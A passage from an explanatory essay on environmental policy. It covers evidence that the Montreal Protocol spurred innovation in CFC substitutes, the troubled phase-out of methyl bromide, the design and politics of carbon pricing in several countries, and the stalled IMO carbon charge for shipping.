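Dugoua found roughly 21 extra patents a year per substitute for 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. The estimate is the rise in patents per substitute minus the rise in patents per pollutant. In an invented example, if patents per substitute rose from 5 a year to 28 while patents per pollutant rose from 5 to 7, the estimated effect would be 23 − 2 = 21 extra patents a year.

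The method works only if both groups would have followed parallel paths without the treaty. Their paths were parallel before 1987, but partly because Dugoua selected the 28 pollutants whose earlier trends were closest to those of the substitutes. The match is therefore only weak evidence that the paths would have stayed parallel.

Difference-in-differences also treats each molecule as a separate case, although nearly 40 percent of the patents on substitutes named more than one. As a check, Dugoua combined all 14 into a single unit, counted each patent once, and applied the synthetic control method. This builds an artificial comparison from a weighted average of other chemicals:

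effect in year t = Sₜ − Σⱼ wⱼ · Hⱼₜ

Here Sₜ is the number of patents that mention any substitute, Hⱼₜ is the number that mention pollutant j, and the weights wⱼ make the weighted average of Hⱼₜ match Sₜ as closely as possible before the treaty. Dugoua fitted the weights on data up to 1985, using the 30 pollutants with the most similar counts. She then repeated the analysis as if the treaty had affected each pollutant in turn, to see how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. The real gap was unusually large by comparison from 1989 for patents and from 1992 for articles.

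| Method | Rise in patents | Rise in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after comparison | 551% | 594% |
| Difference-in-differences | almost 400% | 576% |
| Synthetic control | about 135% | about 177% |

Dugoua rounds the 576 percent to 500 in her introduction. The synthetic control figures are safer to quote because they avoid counting the same document several times. Even by those figures, patenting more than doubled.

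### Had companies hidden their inventions?

Some people suspect that producers had working substitutes and kept them secret until a treaty made them valuable. European chemical companies feared something like this in 1986, when they heard that DuPont had changed its position.

Dugoua answers that companies with hidden inventions would have hurried to patent them before competitors did once the treaty was signed, so applications should have jumped within months. Instead, monthly counts rose gradually over the following two years. Patents mentioning HFC-134a went from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. Of the 566 firms that filed patents on substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 percent of the patents. Secrecy would also have been difficult because suppliers had to test new solvents and refrigerants with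 the customers who would use them.

She does find signs of a head start at DuPont and Allied, the two most active firms. In the weeks after the signing, both applied for patents that other inventors later cited heavily. Companies may also have kept manufacturing know-how they never meant to patent, which her test would miss. But it seems unlikely that they held a large stock of finished inventions, and DuPont's best-known early result, the HFC-134a process, was no secret once it was patented.

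Dugoua also considered whether worried consumers, rather than the treaty, had pushed firms to innovate. Six of the 14 molecules had only industrial uses that consumers would not notice, such as large chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of these six molecules also rose sharply.

Neither of her methods can separate the effect of the 1987 signing from the effects of ratification, the tighter limits of 1990 and 1992, and the national laws that put them into force. The estimates may also include the effects of the scientific findings of March 1988 and DuPont's announcement that month, since both concerned CFCs but not benzene. Some of the work began before the signing, in anticipation of a rule, as when DuPont revived its research programme in 1986. Patent counts are an imperfect measure of progress on refrigerators or foams, and the most frequently cited patents were for medical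 inhalers.

The study tests whether regulation produced substitutes, which is only half of Litfin's comparison. It cannot show whether governments would have signed the treaty if nobody had looked for substitutes in the 1970s.

### From a known molecule to a working refrigerator

The two accounts conflict less once "substitute" is defined. Chemists had known most of the candidate molecules for decades, and the first patents on this family of chemicals date from the 1930s, but Dugoua notes that the compounds were new to the industry. Chemists also knew that a good replacement had to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine. For example, replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12, the common refrigerant, with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32.

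Much of the early reduction also required no new chemicals. Users could recycle CFCs, leak less of them or switch to existing substitutes that suited a particular purpose. American regulators approved HCFC-22 for fast-food packaging foam in 1988. Companies were able to stop producing halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, before chemical alternatives were fully on the market. They cut unnecessary releases and made better use of the large stock they already had, according to Parson's history, which Gareau cites.

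Substitutes for the remaining uses, especially refrigeration and air conditioning, were expensive to develop. Producers had to test them for toxicity, build plants to make them cheaply and redesign equipment to run on them. In 1988 the industry did not expect to sell HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993. DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes that year and over $45 million the next, and by 1989 it was promising commercial production by the end of 1990.

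Dugoua uses this to amend a pessimistic theory. In a model Barrett published in 1994, the cost of cutting pollution stays the same over time, and large agreements form only where countries would have done almost as much alone. Dugoua proposes that each round of cuts makes the next one cheaper, because firms learn from it. Suppose that a government will accept a burden of 6 in each round, that the first half of a phase-out costs 4 and that the second half costs 12. The government agrees only to the first half. If the work done to comply lowers the cost of the second half to 5, the government will then agree to that too, although its political will has not changed. (The numbers are again invented.)

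This fits the sequence from the 50% cut agreed in 1987 to the full phase-outs agreed in 1990 and 1992. It also explains why both camps find support in the record. Substitutes were far enough along for governments to risk a modest target, which then prompted the investment needed for a complete ban. The modest target had to be binding, though. DuPont researched substitutes in the 1970s but stopped, with no binding limit on uses other than aerosols.

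### Methyl bromide

The same treaty had much more trouble with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 percent of the world total, and roughly half of that went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. Ozone scientists considered it an unusually good target because, under some conditions, cutting emissions by a tenth would help as much as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by three years.

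The American government at first wanted to phase out methyl bromide quickly. The Clean Air Act required a phase-out, and in 1992 the government proposed that rich countries stop using the chemical by 2000. France and Israel, which had large producers, objected, and the parties agreed only to a freeze. American growers and the US Department of Agriculture also opposed a ban. In 1997 the parties set a deadline of 2005 for rich countries, with interim cuts of 25, 50 and 70 percent. The United States then relaxed its earlier domestic deadline to match.

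Experts disagreed about the alternatives to methyl bromide. The treaty's technical committee on the chemical included manufacturers who had no plans to sell a replacement, and its members accused each other of bad faith. In 1995 most members thought a 50 percent cut by 2001 was feasible, while a minority was split between those who thought a complete ban was possible and those who would support a cut of only a few percent. By 1998 the committee had reported alternatives for 95 percent of uses and said that no crop needed the chemical. In 2003 it found workable and affordable alternatives for all strawberry and tomato growing. The US government responded with studies of particular growing sites and a University of California, Davis, economic analysis that the California Strawberry Commission had helped to fund.

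The dispute mattered because the parties had created a "critical-use exemption" for methyl bromide that was much easier to obtain than the exemption for CFCs. A country seeking to keep using a CFC had to show that the use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, whereas a government requesting an exemption for methyl bromide had to find that going without it would cause "a significant market disruption". Gareau reports that the parties allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, the year use was supposed to end. That was about 40 percent of total American use in 1991. In 2007 American exemptions still exceeded 5,000 tonnes, compared with 700 for the European Union, and by 2009 the United States held over 90 percent of the world total.

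The United States put some pressure on other parties to obtain the first of these exemptions. When they resisted its request at the 2003 meeting in Nairobi, the American delegate warned that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported international agreements. Gareau interprets this as a threat to leave the treaty.

He explains the contrast with CFCs mainly by who stood to gain. DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, while methyl bromide producers made no alternatives and could only lose. Strawberry growers also feared losing customers to China, which used very little methyl bromide. He also blames a broader shift among American policymakers, from considering what society needed to considering how a rule would affect particular businesses. The commercial explanation is more convincing because it also accounts for behaviour during the CFC phase-out.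 When DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, American carmakers pointed out that 140 million cars had air conditioners that would need refilling. The government, fearing angry drivers, asked DuPont to continue for another year.

### Was methyl bromide a failure of design or of will?

The treaty's main provisions were the same for both chemicals, so they can't explain the difference. The looser exemption clause, which is a matter of design, can explain part of it. But the parties adopted that clause in response to opposition from American agriculture, over European protests, so the weakness in the design was largely due to a lack of political will.

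The objection test supports the same conclusion. Growers and producers first argued that there were no alternatives. When the committee found some, the American argument shifted to the harm that individual growers would suffer. That looks like a pretext, though it may not have been one for every grower. Soils and pests differ, so some farms could lose money even if the average farm saved. Studies of general welfare found the phase-out worthwhile, but it still cost the growers who could influence Washington more than they would accept.

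A different design might have lowered that cost. The Multilateral Fund compensates poorer countries, but Californian strawberry growers had no equivalent. Paying them to switch might have been cheaper than years of argument over exemptions, although Congress would have had to want the phase-out enough to fund the payments.

### How far "limited by design" fits ozone

The CFC phase-out best fits the description of a design problem after 1987. By then governments had decided to act, and the speed of the phase-out depended on toxicity tests, new chemical plants and redesigned machines, and on treaty rules that let the parties tighten limits as this work progressed.

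Political will, more than policy design, was the main obstacle in the early 1980s. Affordable substitutes were missing, and producers had stopped working on them because they didn't expect regulation. A credible limit would have restarted the research, but research alone would not have made customers pay several times the price for substitutes. Governments did have a reason to hesitate, because in 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences put the expected ozone loss at 2 to 4 percent, far below earlier estimates.

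By 1986 industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, and DuPont's progress with HFC-134a suggests that this was realistic. If governments had set a firm limit in 1981, when DuPont already held its patent, industry might have finished the work around the time the treaty was signed.

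## Carbon pricing in national politics

Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas is the main cause of global warming, and economists have for decades recommended putting a price on it. More than 3,500 American economists, including 27 Nobel laureates, signed a 2019 statement in favour of a carbon tax. Most governments have adopted only weak carbon prices or none, so carbon pricing has become the standard example of a good policy that lacked political will, though that description fits some attempts better than others.

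### How a price cuts emissions

Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the government wants to cut their combined emissions by 40 tonnes. Each factory makes its cheapest cuts first, so each further tonne costs more than the last. After q tonnes of cuts, the last tonne costs q dollars at factory A and 3q dollars at factory B, so the total cost is q²/2 dollars at A and 3q²/2 dollars at B.

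If a regulator orders factories A and B to cut 20 tonnes each, A spends $200 and B spends $600, for a total of $800. If the government instead taxes emissions at $30 a tonne, each factory cuts for as long as cutting is cheaper than paying the tax, so A cuts 30 tonnes and B cuts 10. The total cut is still 40 tonnes, but it costs $600. No other split is cheaper, because the last tonne costs $30 at both factories. The government doesn't need to know either factory's costs to get this split.

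A permit market, or cap-and-trade system, gets the same result by limiting the quantity of emissions rather than setting their price. The government issues 160 permits, each allowing one tonne of emissions, and gives 80 to each factory. A can cut cheaply, so it cuts 30 tonnes and sells its 10 spare permits to B at the market price of $30 each.

| Rule | A cuts | B cuts | Cost of cuts | Paid to government |
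|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts by order | 20 | 20 | $800 | $0 |
| Tax of $30 | 30 | 10 | $600 | $4,800 |
| 160 free permits | 30 | 10 | $600 | $0 |

The last column explains much of the politics. Under the tax, the factories pay $30 for each of the 160 tonnes they still emit, a total of $4,800, which is eight times the cost of the cuts. Economists don't count this payment as a loss because the government can give the money back, but the people who pay it do. The factories avoid the payment if permits are free, but not if the government auctions them.

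A carbon tax and a permit market also lead to different results when the government misjudges costs. If cutting emissions turns out to be twice as expensive as expected, a $30 tax reduces them by only 20 tonnes. The permit market still reduces them by 40 tonnes, but the permit price doubles to $60.

### The sulphur dioxide market

Permit trading was unproven when the US Congress applied it in 1990 to sulphur dioxide, the power-plant gas that causes acid rain. Some people objected to selling a right to pollute, and others doubted that the market would work. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins 2012) describes how the market opened in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest coal-fired generating units and expanded in 2000 to about 3,200 units, under a cap of half the 1980 level of emissions. Instruments measured emissions continuously, and a plant without enough permits paid $2,000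 for each excess ton. Nearly every plant complied. Power-plant emissions fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, although coal-fired generation grew by a quarter.

Estimates of the savings compared with conventional regulation range from 15 to 90 percent, depending on which conventional rule the researchers used for comparison. Congress happened to have deregulated the railways years earlier, which helped the market by making low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana cheap in the Midwest. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to that.

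Congress gave the permits away, partly because utilities would have fought an auction. It could give a reluctant state extra permits without raising the total allowed under the cap. The law's one serious flaw was that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency no power to tighten the cap when new evidence showed that sulphur particles were killing people. The agency tried to do so by regulation in 2005, but a court struck this down in 2008. Permits that had cost over $1,200 in 2005 sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction. The Montreal Protocol's parties, by contrast, could tighten their limits without a new law.

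By the late 1990s it was clear that a large permit market could work. But carbon dioxide was harder to cut, because it comes from cars and boilers as well as power plants, and no cheap filter or cleaner grade of coal eliminates most of these emissions.

### Waxman-Markey, 2009–10

The American attempt to copy the sulphur market began with support in both parties. John McCain, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama all backed a national carbon market while running for president in 2007. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey that would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020. The vote was 219 to 212, with 83 percent of Democrats but only 4 percent of Republicans in favour. The Senate gave up on a companion bill in July 2010 without voting on it.

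Opponents called the bill "cap-and-tax". Schmalensee and Stavins find this ironic, because Republican administrations had championed permit trading, first to remove lead from petrol and then to cut sulphur emissions. In 1990, 87 percent of Republicans in each chamber voted for the law that created the sulphur market. The 2009 bill used the same instrument, so the instrument can't explain the change in Republican support. By then the parties had moved apart on nearly everything, and the country was in a deep recession.

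The comparison with 1990 is somewhat unfair to the opponents. Schmalensee and Stavins put the cost of the sulphur programme at $0.5 to $2 billion a year, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that Waxman-Markey would cost $22 billion in 2020, or about $175 per household. Most of the benefit of Waxman-Markey would also have gone to people outside the United States. A senator from a coal state could sincerely support the sulphur programme and reject Waxman-Markey. But few opponents asked for a cheaper version. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, offered a simpler bill that would have returned three-quarters of the revenue to the public, and it never reached a vote either.

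### Two referendums in Washington State

Washington State came close to an experiment on how to use the revenue from a carbon tax. Initiative 732, in 2016, proposed a tax that would start at $15 a tonne, increase to $25 after a year and then rise slowly to $100, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Carbon Emission Tax (2016)*. The state would have used the revenue to lower its sales tax, nearly abolish a tax on manufacturers and supplement the earnings of low-paid workers. Supporters hoped to attract conservatives by leaving total tax revenue unchanged.

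It attracted few of them and lost part of the left. The state Democratic party and leading environmental groups opposed it because they feared it would lose revenue and because plans to spend the money polled better, according to EPIC's *Soren Anderson, Michigan State University* (2017). It won 40.75 percent of the vote (Washington Secretary of State, *November 8, 2016 General Election Results*, 2016).

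In 2018 a coalition of such groups proposed the plan they preferred, Initiative 1631. It would have charged a $15 fee, rising by $2 a year plus inflation, and spent the money on clean energy, forests, water and the communities most affected by pollution. Oil companies paid for most of a record opposition campaign of about $31 million. The fee won 43.44 percent of the vote, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Initiative 1631, Carbon fee*. Meeting the environmental groups' objection therefore gained less than three percentage points, although the gain might have been larger without the oil companies' spending.

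Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, compared the results precinct by precinct. They found that a precinct's ideology, measured by its votes on other ballot measures, explained 90 percent of the variation in support. Expected energy costs explained part of the average voter's opposition. In a 2022 version of the paper, Anderson and colleagues reported that conservatives had preferred the tax-cut plan and liberals the spending plan, so each design gained some voters and lost others. They predicted that no other state was liberal enough to pass either plan. Because these results compare precincts, they better explain why support varied from place to place than why average support was below half.

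Washington's legislature still put a price on carbon in 2021 by creating a permit market, which opened in 2023. When opponents put its repeal on the ballot in November 2024, about 62 percent of voters chose to keep it. Voters may have come to value the projects it paid for, or they may distrust ballot measures that change things, which would fit the "no" majorities in all three votes.

### Australia's price and its repeal

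Australia's first attempt to price carbon failed partly because some supporters of climate policy thought it too weak. Kevin Rudd's Labor government put a bill to create a permit market to the Senate twice in 2009. The opposition leader, Malcolm Turnbull, agreed to a deal before the second vote, and his party replaced him with Tony Abbott by one vote. The Senate then rejected the bill by 41 votes to 33. The five Greens senators voted against it, and their support would have been enough to pass it.

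Julia Gillard, Rudd's successor, promised before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax. She lost her majority and needed the Greens, who wanted a carbon price, to govern. The scheme began in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne, covered roughly 60 percent of national emissions and was due to become a permit market within a few years. The government compensated households with income-tax cuts and higher pensions.

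Abbott campaigned on a promise to "axe the tax" and won the 2013 election. The Senate passed the repeal in July 2014 by 39 votes to 32. The system was working, and emissions from power stations had fallen while it ran, so the change test points to political will as the obstacle. Delivering the compensation through ordinary taxes and pensions did make repeal easier, because Abbott could promise voters that they would keep most of it after the carbon price ended.

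### Canada's consumer charge

Canada tried to avoid that problem by tying the payment to the price. From 2019 the federal government levied a charge on fuel in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own. It started at C$20 a tonne and had reached C$80 by 2024. Most of the money went back to residents as a flat payment, so people who used little fuel got back more than they paid. In the final payment, in April 2025, a family of four received between C$220 and C$456 depending on the province, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025).

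Officials estimated early on that 80 percent of households received more than they paid. But in 2024, at least half of households gained in only four of eight provinces, according to research cited in the C.D. Howe Institute's *From Rebate to Rate Cut*.

The 2035 Initiative's short brief *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing* summarizes a 2022 study by Matto Mildenberger and three other political scientists, which tested whether the rebates had increased support for carbon pricing. The researchers surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the first payments. Support barely changed in Ontario and rose by five points in Saskatchewan, to 32 percent. Only 55 percent of Ontarians knew they had received a rebate, and their average estimate of the amount was C$149, when the true average was C$217.

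The researchers showed a random half of their respondents in the two provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate amount. Support for the policy did not change, which suggests that ignorance was not the whole problem. Respondents became more likely to think that the charge cost them more than they got back, and this shift was concentrated among Conservative voters.

Switzerland returns about two-thirds of its carbon tax revenue to businesses and the public, and residents receive their share as a discount on their health insurance. After more than ten years, 85 percent of the Swiss surveyed did not know they received it. Showing them the discount made them somewhat more favourable to the existing tax, but no more willing to see it rise. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have increased both the tax and the rebate.

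The brief recommends making the payments more visible. The experiments don't rule out that this would help, since reading about a rebate in a survey differs from receiving a cheque every few months. A rough test came in 2022, when Canada replaced the annual tax credit with quarterly payments, though many arrived in bank accounts under labels that few people would have recognised. Support for carbon pricing fell from 65 percent in December 2021 to 63 percent a year later and 46 percent in October 2023, according to the OECD's *Exploring Opportunities to Increase Canadians’ Awareness and Understanding*, the published plan of a Canadian government experiment. Other prices were also rising, and Pierre Poilievre, who became Conservative leader in 2022, made the carbon charge his main target. The quarterly payments may have prevented a steeper fall in support, but they didn't save the policy.

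In 2023 the government exempted home heating oil after Liberal members from the Atlantic provinces asked for relief, and other groups immediately wanted exemptions too. Mark Carney ended the charge on his first day as prime minister in March 2025. Global News' *Carney says consumer carbon price eliminated ‘immediately’* (2025) notes that many of the ministers who applauded had voted for the charge in 2018. British Columbia dropped its own carbon tax, which dated from 2008, at the same time. Parliament's repeal of the federal charge became law in March 2026.

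The separate price on large industrial emitters, which few voters ever see, survived. MoneySense's *Why Canada is ending the consumer price on carbon* reports a claim by Steven Guilbeault, a former environment minister, that it cut emissions three times as much as the consumer charge. But in Alberta, the centre of the oil industry, provincial rule changes in December 2025 drove the price of emission credits as low as C$17 a tonne, according to Global News' *Feds didn’t push carbon price backstop in Alberta in show of co-operation* (2026). The federal government could have imposed its own system but chose not to. In May 2026 the two governments agreed on a minimum credit price from 2030 and a slower schedule for raising the official price. Under the old schedule, the official price would have reached C$170 in 2030; Mondaq's *Canada’s Carbon Markets In Transition* gives the new figure as C$115.

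### Where carbon prices have lasted

These defeats are famous partly because they happened in English-speaking countries. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway, Sweden and Denmark followed within about two years. Sweden's tax has risen from roughly €25 a tonne to well over €100. The government introduced it as part of a large reform that also cut income taxes, and for many years charged industry a much lower rate than households.

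The European Union also began with a tax, which the Commission proposed in 1992. The proposal failed to win the consent of every member state, which EU rules require for a tax. A permit market counted as environmental policy, which needed only a qualified majority, and one opened in 2005. Changing the instrument removed each government's veto, so the policy could pass without winning over the tax's opponents. The market's early rules let governments issue too many permits, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007 and stayed below €10 for much of the following decade. Lawmakers then created a reserve that withdraws surplus permits, and by early 2023 the price had reached €100. Emissions from the power stations and factories in the market are about half their 2005 level, though cheaper renewable energy and subsidies contributed to the fall. A second market, for heating and road fuel, was meant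 to start in 2027, but in late 2025 lawmakers agreed to delay it to 2028.

China's national carbon market opened in 2021 for power stations and has since added steel, cement and aluminium. It is the largest in the world by emissions covered, but it limits emissions per unit of output, so total emissions can rise if production does. The price has mostly been below $15 a tonne.

The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), which presents the Bank's annual *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing*, reports that carbon taxes and permit markets cover just over 29 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions. There are 87 such policies, seven more than a year earlier. The share would reach about a third if several large emerging economies start the systems they are preparing. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, double the price ten years ago. Averaged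 over all emissions, including unpriced ones, it is about $6. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne does $190 of damage.

The growth in carbon pricing revenue came from permit markets. Their revenue rose by 13 percent in 2025, while carbon tax revenue fell by 20 percent, largely because of Canada, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* (2026).

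Governments are often willing to price carbon at a modest level, mainly for industry. Higher prices on household fuel have lasted in fewer places. Austria is an exception. It began paying residents a visible climate bonus in 2022, abolished the bonus in 2025 to save money, and kept the carbon price.

### Kyoto's missing penalty

Free-riding and leakage give even a willing government reason to hold back. A treaty could counter both, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did not. It limited industrialised countries' emissions for 2008 to 2012. A country that missed its limit was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could ask for a looser one or refuse one. Countries that stayed out faced no penalty. The United States never ratified, and Canada, which was far above its limit, withdrew in 2011 without paying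 anything.

The US Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any agreement that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the American economy. The Paris Agreement of 2015 met the first objection by having every party make a pledge, and none of the pledges is legally binding. President Trump withdrew the United States from it twice, saying it was costly and unfair to American workers. The Senate and Trump raised their objections almost twenty years apart, but removing the exemption was evidently not enough to keep the United States in the agreement.

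In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a remedy he called a climate club. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, a much broader penalty than the Montreal Protocol's trade measures. In his model of 15 regions, no large group held together without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25, tariffs of a few percent brought most of the world into the club.

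The club's weakness is that the net cost of joining rises much faster than the carbon price. The two factories above can stand for a whole country that sells $20,000 of goods to the club and gains $100 from its own 40 tonnes of cuts. At a carbon price of $30, those cuts cost $600, so joining costs the country $500 on balance. A 3 percent tariff would cost it $600 if its exporters had to absorb all of it, so it joins. At a price of $60, the factories cut 80 tonnes, which costs $2,400 and brings the country $200. The country is then better off staying out unless the tariff exceeds 11 percent. Nordhaus found the same pattern, and at $100 even a 10 percent tariff left much of the world outside. World trade rules don't allow such a tariff at present, and governments outside the club could retaliate.

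The EU's border charge, which took effect in January 2026, is more limited. Importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity must pay the EU's permit price for the carbon emitted in making them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose making a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions, the EU price is €75 and the exporting country charges €10. The importer will owe 2 × (75 − 10) = €130 once the EU finishes phasing out free permits for its own steelmakers in 2034. If the exporting country raised its price to €75, its treasury would collect that €130 instead.

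European governments want the carbon border charge because it protects their steelmakers, so it is a more believable threat than Nordhaus's tariff. But it puts little pressure on countries that sell Europe few of the goods it covers. India, which has protested strongly against the charge, launched a carbon market in 2026, and Turkey is preparing one. The timing suggests that the charge helped, although both countries had been planning markets for years.

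### How far "limited by will" fits carbon

The American bill and the Australian repeal fit the label best. Both countries had a workable instrument available, Australia's was already running, and the outcome depended on a few legislators and a change of government. Canada's case is more mixed. The charge appeared in the price of every litre of petrol, while the rebate arrived a few times a year and many people didn't notice it. This design flaw made voters believe they were bearing a larger burden. Evidence from Canada and Switzerland suggests that correcting it would have gained a few points of support, which was too little against a major party committed to repeal.

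Policy design also includes making alternatives affordable, which gets less attention in these disputes. A family with a petrol car and a gas boiler can't respond to a higher carbon price until it can afford to replace them, so it pays the higher price for years. Where electric cars and heat pumps are cheap, the same carbon price is a smaller burden. Subsidies that lower their cost may therefore do more to win support for a future carbon price than a better rebate would.

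At the international level, the lack of a penalty for countries that stayed out was a gap in design. But Kyoto's negotiators knew about Montreal's trade measures, which were ten years old and appeared to work, and did not adopt anything similar. A penalty on carbon would have had to cover far more trade than one on refrigerants, and few governments wanted to impose it on their trading partners or risk facing it themselves. Governments have since drafted a carbon price for international shipping that ports could enforce against ships of any flag, but they have not adopted it.

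## The carbon price for shipping that was drafted but not adopted

Ships carry more than 80 percent of world trade and produce nearly 3 percent of greenhouse gas emissions. National carbon prices mostly don't cover them, because ships burn their fuel between countries and owners can register them almost anywhere. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, has 176 member states, which agreed unanimously in 2023 to reach net-zero emissions by or around 2050. They then drafted a rule to meet that goal, the Net-Zero Framework. Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, it included a way to reach ships from countries that stay out, but it stalled anyway.

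### How the charge would work

The framework would amend MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. According to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025), it would apply to ocean-going ships over 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume), which emit 85 percent of shipping's carbon dioxide.

The draft limits a ship's emissions per unit of energy, so owners can comply by changing fuel without sailing less. It sets a strict limit and a looser one, and both fall every year from 2028 to 2035. According to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*, a ship pays $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. A ship that does better than the strict limit earns surplus units, which it can sell to other ships.

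In 2028 the strict limit would be 17 percent below a reference value of 93.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, and the looser limit would be 4 percent below it. A ship that burned 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil that year would get about 400 million megajoules from it. If the fuel were exactly at the reference value, the ship would emit 37,320 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Part of the ship's emissions | Tonnes | Price per tonne | Payment |
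|---|---|---|---|
| Above the looser limit (4%) | 1,493 | $380 | $567,000 |
| Between the limits (13%) | 4,852 | $100 | $485,000 |
| Below the strict limit (83%) | 30,976 | $0 | $0 |

The total is about $1.05 million, or $105 for each tonne of fuel. That would add 12 percent to the $863 that Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) lists as the Singapore price of fuel oil on 4 December 2026. By 2035, when the limits would be 43 and 30 percent below the reference value, the same ship would owe about $4.7 million at the same prices. (The draft fixes the prices only up to 2030.)

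The higher price is meant to make clean fuel worth buying. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026) reports that in October conventional fuel cost $22.78 per gigajoule in Singapore and sustainable methanol cost $48.47, a difference of about $26. A gigajoule of fuel oil causes 93 kilograms of emissions, which would cost $35 at the higher price and $9 at the lower one. If methanol caused almost no emissions, a ship that could burn it would save money by replacing the first 4 percent of its fuel and lose money by replacing more. The framework would therefore create a small market for clean fuel at first and a much larger one by 2035.

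The payments would go into a Net-Zero Fund to reward low-emission ships and help developing countries. The framework relies on port inspections to enforce the rule, which MARPOL already provides for. MARPOL's parties must treat ships from non-member states no more favourably than their own, so an owner whose ship needs to call at ports that enforce the rule can't escape it by registering the ship in a country that rejects it.

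MARPOL's rules don't let any single state block an amendment. The IMO's environment committee approves a draft and circulates it for six months, after which a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting can adopt it. The amendment takes effect about 16 months later unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage, object. Parliaments don't have to ratify it, so the US Senate would have had no vote.

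### The vote that supporters lost

In April 2025 the committee approved the framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. That was 80 percent of the votes cast, well over the two-thirds that adoption would require in October. But even if all 63 supporters had voted in favor again, opponents could have blocked adoption with 32 votes, which they could have reached by persuading 16 of the 24 members that had abstained.

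In August, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025) set out the US government's objections. It called the framework a global carbon tax on Americans by "an unaccountable UN organization". The four cabinet secretaries argued that the framework required expensive fuels that were not available at global scale, that this requirement would benefit China, and that the framework would shut out liquefied natural gas (LNG) and biofuels, in which American industry leads. They told other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate".

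In October, a week before the vote, the United States made its threats specific. The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025) lists sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions on ships' crews. President Trump also said on social media that the United States would not comply with the charge.

The framework never came to a vote. *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Singapore proposed a delay and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on it. On 17 October the members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. Adjournment needed only a simple majority, so it was easier to pass than the framework, which needed two-thirds. Some of the 57 may have wanted more time rather than a defeat, but the 49 who voted against adjournment were far short of two-thirds of the 106 votes cast.

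The committee had approved the same text in April, so a new flaw in the design can't explain the result. The threats are the obvious explanation. Delegates from many developing countries described the American pressure as "bullying", and Dialogue Earth reports that some delegates were in tears and that some governments dropped their support for tough rules.

In an invented example using the earlier terms, a small exporting country will accept a burden of 5 (its willingness, W) and the framework would impose a burden of 3 (C), so it votes yes. A threatened tariff worth 4 raises C to 7, and the country votes for delay although its opinion of the framework has not changed. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures penalized countries for staying outside the treaty, whereas the United States threatened to penalize countries for supporting one, and its threats were aimed at countries with much less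 to trade than it had.

The number of votes the threats changed is uncertain, since few governments will admit to having given in. Some developing countries had their own reasons to oppose the charge, including a fear that it would raise food prices. Martin Kröger, head of the German shipowners' association, also blamed the European Union. In cash.ch's *Klimaschutz-Paket für die Schifffahrt vorerst gescheitert*, he says the EU stayed too quiet and could have changed the meeting's outcome by offering to fit its regional shipping rules into a global system.

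### A year of talks and a second delay

The committee met again in spring 2026. DatamarNews' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* counted 55 countries in favour of the framework and 51 that wanted to reopen or weaken it substantially. These were positions, not votes, and the counts must be approximate because they add up to more than the "nearly 100" delegations that spoke. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026) announced that members could submit new amendments and that a decision might follow on 4 December.

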